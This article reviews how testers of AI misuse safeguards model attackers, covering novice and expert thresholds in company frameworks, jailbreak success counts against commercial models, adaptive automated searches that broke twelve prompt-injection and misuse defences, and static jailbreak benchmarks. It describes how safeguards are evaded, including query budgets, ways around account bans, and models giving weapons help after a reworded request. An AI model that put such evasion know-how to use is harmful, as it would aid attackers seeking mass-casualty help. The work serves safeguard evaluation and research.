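# Adversary models in tests of AI misuse safeguards

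## What an adversary model specifies

Companies that offer large AI models to the public protect them with misuse safeguards, measures that stop users from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for producing a pathogen or working code for a cyberattack. A developer can train the model to refuse these requests, run a classifier (a separate program that screens what users send and what the model returns), and monitor accounts and ban those that keep asking. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests such measures, describes them as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The document does not cover measures against theft of the model.

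A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so a person who has one no longer has to work around the safeguards afresh for each request. Definitions of "universal" differ. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires the jailbreak to turn any question into a prompt that gets the same response as a model without safeguards would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. More jailbreaks qualify under the 75% rule, so a tester who reports finding no universal jailbreak makes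 a stronger claim under that rule.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's or a tester's consent, to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers stand in for real attackers, often imperfectly. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, lists this among the field's main difficulties, because an organisation may be unable to reproduce a real attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, and a realistic imitation may itself be dangerous or unethical. Readers of a test result therefore need to distinguish the red-teamers from the attackers they represented.

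The last basic term is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other means at hand. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the usual way to measure it, which is to give people a task and compare those who have AI assistance with those who have existing tools such as internet search. Uplift depends on both the model and the person using it. An answer that saves a trained chemist ten minutes might save a beginner several months, or might be useless because the beginner cannot tell whether it is right.

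### The parts of an adversary model

An adversary model describes the attacker whom the testers have in mind. It goes by several names. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes it part of misuse threat modelling, in which the developer asks what kinds of threat actors might be involved and what they would do with the model's capabilities. Microsoft's red team names an "Actor" for each operation, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). NIST uses the term "threat profile" and notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state need separate profiles even where both would exploit the same capability.

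Clymer and colleagues give a value for nearly every part of an adversary model. Their paper is a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer and the attacker are both imaginary, so the values illustrate how to fill in an adversary model and are not evidence about real attackers.

**Goal.** The attacker in the safety case wants to cause large-scale harm by one defined route. Experts translate that route into a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get the model to answer them. Timm and colleagues use 360 such requests, spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The goal also determines how many answers the attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few answers would be enough to do serious damage.

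**Jailbreaking skill.** The safety case gives no number for this setting. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, so that their skill sets an upper bound on what a novice could manage. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random from a pool of 67 known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither method found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so in this test skill multiplied the success rate only where safeguards were weak.

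**Subject expertise.** The imagined attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the harmful field. Testers can reflect this in the scoring. In the most realistic version that Clymer and colleagues consider, red-teamers do not know the right answers and receive a large penalty for each wrong one they submit, since a real novice would waste time acting on it. Clymer and colleagues choose a version without the penalty, which is easier for the attacker. The AI Security Institute suggests that testers concerned about inexperienced attackers can take their prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced people.

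**Knowledge of the defence.** The red team in the safety case knows at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. If the developer intends to publish a description of the safeguards at launch, the red team must have it beforehand. NIST asks for the same, and also asks testers to disclose where their red team knew less than it might have.

**Type of access.** An attacker's access can range from a chat window to the model's code and parameters. The safety case covers an assistant that users reach through the developer's servers. Timm and colleagues also work through the developers' servers and send each attack as one message, sometimes with prepared follow-ups.

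**Queries.** This heading covers both the number of attempts and the number of successful answers the attacker can use. Timm and colleagues prepared 1,500 attacks in all, while the red team in the safety case can make as many attempts as it likes, though each one takes time. The safety case puts the number of successful answers the attacker can use at no more than three a day, on the reasoning that a novice spends the rest of the day on other work.

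**Persistence after an account ban**

The imagined developer checks users' identities, so a banned novice cannot easily open a new account. Nobody loses an account during the main test. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds hours to their recorded time to represent the delay. A separate red team measures this delay by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use. This approach assumes that the attacker comes back after a ban.

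**Time and money.** An attempt counts as serious only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and the novice has less than $30,000. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the novice's budget would cover either many times over. But those estimates apply only to someone who has the toolkit that the FAR.AI team had assembled, and a novice without it would have to find someone who has it.

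**Other models and helpers.** The red team in the safety case may use other AI models, research papers, social media, crowd-work platforms and black markets, because a novice could use them too. The imagined developer even buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford. Timm and colleagues point out that someone blocked by one company's safeguards can simply take the same request to a company with weaker ones.

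### The five steps of the AI Security Institute

In the Institute's guidance, this description is part of a longer procedure. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers, and the accompanying post sets out five steps.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. The Institute sorts them into system safeguards, which keep someone who has access from reaching harmful behaviour, access safeguards, which keep threat actors out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.
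3. It gathers evidence that they work, for instance from red-teaming, from fixed sets of test requests or from automated attacks, and brings in third parties to collect the evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made in step one, and ideally shows that justification to outsiders.

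All the later steps depend on the first. A developer can start from its usage policy and turn a ban on malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. The AI Security Institute adds that it is "valuable" for such a claim to include the threat actors considered and any assumptions made. This understates their importance, because these details determine what is being claimed. The sample requirement in the post mentions only "users", which covers both teenagers and intelligence services, and no amount of evidence gathered in step three could settle whether safeguards hold against all of them. A red team can start testing the requirement implied by the safety case, which Clymer and colleagues wrote to follow the same five steps: the safeguards must keep the risk below a set threshold when lone novices with less than $30,000 spend weeks on a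 particular route to harm.

Developers also need to name the attacker in step one so that they have something to compare the red team with when they choose it in step three. NIST advises them to compare the two on expertise, resources and time. If the red team falls short, NIST advises making its task easier, for example by giving it more access or splitting a complex task into pieces.

### One safeguard and three attackers

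A hypothetical safeguard stops 99% of single attempts, so an attacker who tries once and gives up has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. If all attackers were like this, the developer could reasonably call the safeguard strong.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 500 times has about a 99.3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer and can expect about five. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

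How bad that is depends on the rest of the adversary model. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has just under a 10% chance of any success, and making all 500 attempts takes about 50 accounts. If the plan needs thirty separate answers, five are not enough, and at this rate the attacker needs some 3,000 attempts, which may be more work than the answers are worth. These figures also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the safeguard instead always fails on one request in a hundred and always holds on the rest, a person who repeats a blocked request 500 times gets nothing.

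The third attacker is a team that can see when the safeguard blocks it and changes its approach. Suppose its first 100 attempts do no better than anyone else's, but the team learns enough from them to succeed one time in five. Ten further attempts then give it an 89% chance of getting through at least once. If the method carries over to other questions, the thirty answers take about 150 attempts. The developer has changed nothing, and the 99% figure is still correct for people who attack without learning.

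So "the safeguard is robust" is true for the first attacker and false for the third. For the second, it depends on the attacker's accounts and patience and how many answers they need. The claim can't be checked until someone specifies the attacker. Published results need to be read the same way. Timm and colleagues leave out attackers who adjust to the model's responses, mainly because such searches require too many resources to run across thousands of combinations, and they acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence about attackers who use a fixed list of known tricks, but much weaker evidence about the learning team.

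Few people who test safeguards would dispute this, but they disagree about which attacker to judge a safeguard against. A developer has to decide whether to release a model and cannot wait for tests against every conceivable attacker. A safeguard that would stop nearly every amateur may fail against one patient specialist, who may then publish the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend putting simple techniques first, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more capable than the novices they represent, but also warn that overly cautious tests can raise false alarms and burden companies for no gain.

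## The case for testing against novices

Large AI companies set many of their safety thresholds with a low-skilled attacker in mind, someone who wants to cause mass harm but does not know how. The case for this choice begins with the claim that extremists have lacked the ability to carry out mass-casualty attacks more often than the will, which Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. Bomb-making manuals and virology papers have always circulated, but readers cannot learn from them why a particular circuit is dead or a culture failed, which a model may be able to explain. Klempner's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which had money and motive but still failed often because it lacked practical know-how. The example shows that know-how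 is scarce, but it fits the novice less well because Aum was an organised group, not a beginner working alone.

Experts need this help less. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests that highly skilled hacking groups may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The Forum's earlier *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that companies' safety frameworks are most useful where a model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, for example by letting low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.

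There are also many more novices than experts. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main scenarios for weapons of mass destruction in May 2025 involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 novices would each attempt an attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 1%. Ten experts would also try, and the model raises their chance from 20% to 22%. The model then adds about 9.9 expected successes among the novices and 0.2 among the experts. A safeguard that stops only novices would prevent nearly all the added successes, even though each expert is still far more likely to succeed than each novice. But if an expert's attack did fifty times as much damage as a novice's, the two groups would add about the same expected harm.

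### How developers write the novice into their thresholds

A threshold in these frameworks is a level of capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI's definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is more than a complete beginner has. Fortune (2025), reporting OpenAI's worry about "novice uplift", described novices more loosely as people with limited scientific knowledge.

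OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model at the High level. In biology and chemistry, this means safeguards against misuse by outside users, as well as security controls. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. These levels may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

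Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic then undertakes to maintain or improve a package it calls ASL-3 protections:

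- classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful exchanges
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers
- red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and threat intelligence
- security controls.

CB-2 assumes a much stronger attacker: a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and the resulting weapon must be new and able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Until May 2026, the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set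 of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level, which Google DeepMind (2025) added in April 2026, covers the same actors where the harm would be significant but not severe. At either level, Google develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that risk before an external release. At the critical level, the assessment also needs a safety case.

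Google's wording describes the attacker's resources, so it could include a trained virologist working alone with little money. Google also uses this attacker to decide how well to protect the model from theft. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to carry out the most sophisticated thefts, so it recommends a moderate level of security.

Cyber thresholds are less explicit about novices. The Frontier Model Forum describes a consensus among its members on two thresholds, one for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. It adds that the frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled actors, but the thresholds it collected in January 2026 often don't mention an attacker.

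| Company | Attacker in the cyber threshold | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive operations | Finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | Enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | High-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale |
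| Meta | None | Automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks, exploitation of unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or fraud on a large scale |
| Microsoft | High: low to medium skill. Critical: low skill, or well-resourced experts | High: highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: exploiting major vulnerabilities (low skill) or new strategies against hardened targets (experts) |
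| OpenAI | None | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: doing so across many hardened systems without human help, or planning and running new attacks from a general goal |

Only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill level, and Amazon's attacker already has some training. The other four companies describe what the model can do, so testers have to decide how skilled a user to assume. Anthropic's current policy no longer has a separate threshold for cyberattacks.

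Companies also make different assumptions about which tools a novice would have without the model. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with what is available now, as the Frontier Model Forum reports. Updating the baseline avoids holding back models that add nothing to what rivals already offer, but it also permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each help a novice slightly more than the last, the novice may end up far more capable without any model having crossed a threshold.

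### A test that played a lone individual

Klempner describes a test that Alice, an AI trust and safety company, ran in February 2026 using the low-skilled attacker as its model. Alice's researchers played a lone individual seeking help with weapons, mainly in biology, virology and explosives. They talked to several leading models in their default configuration through an anonymised cloud workspace. They used only conversation and persuasion, with no technical exploits, and at first left their harmful intent implicit. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology then reviewed the answers. An answer counted as a safeguard failure only if the specialists judged it both highly unsafe and detailed enough to act on.

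In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with highly dangerous biological materials, from acquiring them to deploying them, without triggering its safety filters. In another, a model refused a request about an explosive device and then answered it after a trivial change of wording. Klempner concludes that developers should assess where a whole conversation is heading, because a model that checks each message separately can refuse one step of a plan and help with the next. He also wants refusals to have consequences, so that a user cannot simply try again.

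A conversation that gets past a safeguard is itself a jailbreak, so the test shows how little jailbreaking skill an attacker may need, but not how often such an attacker would succeed. Klempner does not identify the models that failed or give the number of sessions or a success rate, so the 54-page session may have been typical or the worst of hundreds. The test had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it did not measure uplift. The specialists who judged the answers knew far more than the person the researchers were playing, and only trials with real novices could show whether a beginner could use such advice. Klempner also works at Alice, which has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail. Even so, the test produced at least two well-documented failures, and one is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always stops unskilled people.

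### The novice who is good at jailbreaking

The main objection is that someone can know little biology and still be very good at getting past safeguards. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject, which would include a software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI's definition concerns knowledge of the harmful field, and Google's concerns resources. None of the three companies specifies jailbreaking skill. A tester who takes "novice" to mean a beginner at both biology and jailbreaking will therefore overestimate how well the safeguards would stop this engineer.

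The engineer may not need the skill, because people who find jailbreaks sometimes share or sell them. Anthropic relies on this possibility in its argument from numbers, since it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many users an unguarded model. In that scenario, one skilled person finds the jailbreak and novices use it. A test in which everyone has only the skill of an average novice leaves that person out. Using skilled red-teamers, as Clymer and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

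Defenders of the novice standard can accept all this and still reply that getting past one safeguard once is not enough. A novice needs more help than an expert and so has to ask more questions, which gives monitoring more chances to catch them. Suppose a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful exchange. An expert who needs three answers has a 14% chance of being caught, while a novice who needs sixty has a 95% chance. If the developer then bans the account and fixes the weakness, a novice who copied someone else's jailbreak cannot get it working again. Anthropic accordingly recommends, as the industry standard at CB-1, that safeguards be hard to get past "reliably" and "sustainably", which allows for occasional failures.

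Klempner's rule is that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort of advancing a plot doubles. By that rule, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort, so a safeguard that makes an attack ten times as laborious leaves 100 attackers out of 1,000. He adds that people behave differently when they believe someone knows who they are, which is a reason for identity checks even where a determined person could evade them.

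The reply is sound for novices who act alone and have to find their own way back in. But Klempner gives no figures for his rule, and a shared jailbreak could undo the effect by lowering the effort again for everyone at once. His own test also counts against the assumption that long conversations expose the attacker. The 5% calculation holds only if the monitor has an independent chance of detecting the attacker at every exchange. In the 54-page session, the model's filters did not react over dozens of pages, which suggests that a monitor that misses the start of a conversation may also miss the rest.

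### Experts, and models that act

Testing against novices is harder to justify where a company's own thresholds include experts. Microsoft's Critical level for cyber covers well-resourced experts as well as people with little skill, and Anthropic's CB-2 covers a team with scientific training and a large budget. A red team that imitates a novice provides no evidence about whether safeguards would stop the team in CB-2. Anthropic doesn't promise that they would. At CB-2 it commits to at least ASL-3, the same set of protections it applies at CB-1. It recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Severity also matters more here. In the invented example, ten experts mattered as much as a thousand novices when severity differed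 by a factor of fifty, and a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 could easily exceed that factor.

The claim that experts gain little has weakened too. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's definitions and findings, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, the novice threshold, and could save even experts substantial time. A model that reaches this threshold may therefore already be useful to experts, whom the threshold does not mention. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar gap in cyber frameworks, which generally leave out the highly skilled and well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

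Novices are less dangerous than experts because they are less able to understand advice and carry it out, but a model that can act as well as advise may not need its user to have that ability. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when the user supplies only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

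When a model can carry out an attack by itself, the user's knowledge of hacking matters much less, while jailbreaking skill and access matter more. Limits based on what a novice could do in a day, such as the three answers that Clymer and colleagues allow, also stop being useful, because an automated attack does not depend on the attacker's free time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such an attack could run continuously against many targets at once. Testers can still assume a user who knows nothing about hacking, but they have to measure what the model accomplishes after a single successful jailbreak, because the user's inexperience no longer limits the damage.

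## The case for testing against attackers who study the defence

A tester who assumes the attacker is a novice in biology or hacking must still decide how much the attacker knows about the safeguard. The tester can try jailbreaks that already circulate online, or ask someone to study the safeguard and work out how to beat it. The second approach produces an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted for the defence under test. Many security researchers think only adaptive attacks can reveal whether a defence works, because a defence that blocks known jailbreaks may only have learned to recognise those.

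The idea dates back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Modern cryptographers go further and call a system secure only if it holds against every attacker within a stated limit on computing power.

Machine-learning researchers relearned this with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that a model misclassifies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers kept publishing defences at leading conferences and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, they and Anish Athalye published a paper on defences that give "a false sense of security", and in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others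 published a study of adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) traces today's methods to that study and says credible safety claims about language models require adaptive evaluation.

Tests against attackers who study the defence are harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. For image classifiers, an algorithm that needed little compute usually found better attacks than a person could. For language models, one well-known algorithm makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short string of text, and skilled people often find better attacks by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers now reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run generic algorithms with little compute, and that testing is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

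### Twelve defences

Carlini and Tramèr also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, with colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The team attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text of the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen for attacks.
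- Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop users from misusing a model. The other ten defences address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page to make the model act against its user. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about misuse safeguards.

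Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. A black-box attacker has neither but may see scores, which are the probabilities the model gives to each possible output. At the third level, the attacker sees only the finished reply, as an ordinary customer would.

The attacker has large computing resources at every level, because the team wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat a defence in 24 hours, the defence lacks the kind of security that a good cipher gets from computational difficulty.

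The automated attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, and revising the most promising attempts. One trains an attacking model through 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. Another uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. When attacking a filter, this search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

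The original papers on most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Against RPO, the trained attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and a white-box method on 96%. The trained attacker succeeded on all of them against Circuit Breakers. It also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that their defence missed almost no attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing AI agents. The search attack raised that to 96%.

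For the remaining seven defences, Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack from AgentDojo and their adaptive search. The table gives attack success rates on two of the models they used.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
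| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the undefended model was safe, but the adaptive search succeeded in three-quarters of cases. PIGuard and MELON also appeared to be perfect defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro until the attacker could adapt.

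The stated aim affects how to read the last column. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That is a failure if the question is whether the defence works, but a developer deciding whether to use it might find a reduction of more than a third useful. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. They accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard gave partial protection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

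The MELON test also separates the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of learning by trial and error. On a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with full details. Secrecy helped a little, but most of the attacker's success came from feedback on its attempts.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested held, but this result does not extend to every kind of defence. They left out systems that lock an agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. They add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

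He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap with a similar set of prompt-injection defences. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. This may overstate the gap, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. They then trained their own defence, which held six adaptive attacks to average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. If outsiders get similar results, at least some defences can withstand adaptive attacks.

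### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition, limited to prompt injection, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant instructions that would mislead an AI agent, watched what the agent did and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be present, so they could adapt to what they saw but could not study the defence's design.

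At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

At most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on any of the six models in that part of the competition, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks.

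### Attackers as they behave in practice

The main objection is that few real attackers behave like the ones in the study. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), writing for Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, make this argument in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They want researchers to ask who the malicious users are, what they want, how many there are and how much computing power they have, and then to test against those people. In these tests, an attacker who works through a company's servers should get a limited number of queries, because the company can ban accounts and fix weaknesses during the attack.

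Wang and colleagues also object to tests in which the attacker has the model's parameters but uses them only to write better prompts. Someone with that much access could usually retrain the model for a few steps and remove its safeguards altogether. They concede that white-box tests can still help a developer who wants a wide margin of safety before offering a model through its own servers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues support the argument with Microsoft's experience of testing more than 100 products, in which basic techniques often worked as well as methods that need access to a model's internals. They note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than machine-generated ones. They also cite research by Apruzzese and others on 100 web pages that appeared to have been altered to evade a machine-learning phishing filter. The changes were simple, such as cropping or stretching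 a logo.

The phishing study included only pages that evaded the filter, so it shows what attackers did when simple changes were enough, but not what they would do if the filter blocked those changes. Some would give up and others would try something harder. For a well-defended model, the proportion who would keep trying matters more than the methods people use on a weakly defended one.

The objection about access applies to the two misuse defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. In the attacks on them, the scoring depended partly on how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful text, and a customer who sees only finished replies does not have that information. The tests showed that the defences fail against a well-equipped attacker, but not how well an ordinary customer would do against them.

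Limits on queries rule out only some adaptive attacks. A company would notice 256,000 harmful queries from one account. But when the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded, the median number of queries it needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. If a similar search worked for misuse, a ban after ten failed attempts would stop at least half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, unless the attacker had another account. A ban after 200 would stop far fewer. The paper's experiments did not include bans, so the results don't measure how well bans would work.

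The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues want testers to prioritise long conversations over single messages, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks often fail when a user adapts by changing approach over several turns. They object to assuming that attackers have unlimited resources and unrealistic access, but they do not recommend replacing adaptive attackers with a fixed list of attacks.

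### What a fixed list of attacks can show

A static attack set is a list of known attacks that testers run unchanged against every system. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, has built one for jailbreaks. Testers send a model harmful requests in plain form, send them again using known jailbreaks, and measure how far the share of safe answers falls. In version 0.5, released in October 2025, the share fell by an average of about 20 percentage points across 39 text models, and 35 of the models received a lower grade under attack.

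*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) specifies an attacker who sends one message, sees only the reply and never adjusts the attack. The jailbreaks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The results cover 11 jailbreaks, 264 harmful requests and eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for requests about weapons capable of mass harm.

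A failure on such a test is informative whoever the real attacker is. If a model gives dangerous help in response to a jailbreak that anyone can look up, its developer cannot object that the tester assumed too much skill. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, deliberately uses public jailbreaks so that developers cannot excuse a failure by saying the defence was built for stronger attackers.

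A pass shows only that a safeguard has cleared a lower bar, as in FAR.AI's test of commercial models. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors with published prompts, acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the detector is a stronger opponent. In the MLCommons test, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests or produced answers that the automated judge misread. None of these explanations would guarantee protection against a new jailbreak.

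Fixed sets are cheaper to run than adaptive attacks. He and colleagues cut their adaptive test to 40 cases because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Fixed sets also let testers compare models, because each model faces the same requests, attacks and judge. MLCommons argues that organisations otherwise test against different collections of attacks and cannot reproduce each other's results. But results are comparable only within one version. The average fall was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because they changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

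The judge is another weakness. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all benchmark answers. It flagged 18.65% under attack, so its error rates must have differed between the two sets of answers. Maple and colleagues say that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise, but that the judge was consistent enough to rank models.

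A developer can also train a model on a published set, which raises its score without making it harder to jailbreak in other ways. To prevent this, MLCommons withholds the exact attacks. The protection is incomplete, because the techniques are already public and the 264 requests came from an open practice set. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark measures only the harms its designers had in mind, so it cannot replace people looking for new ones.

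### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Neither Nasr's group nor Wang's names a result that would change its view, but their arguments imply what it would have to be.

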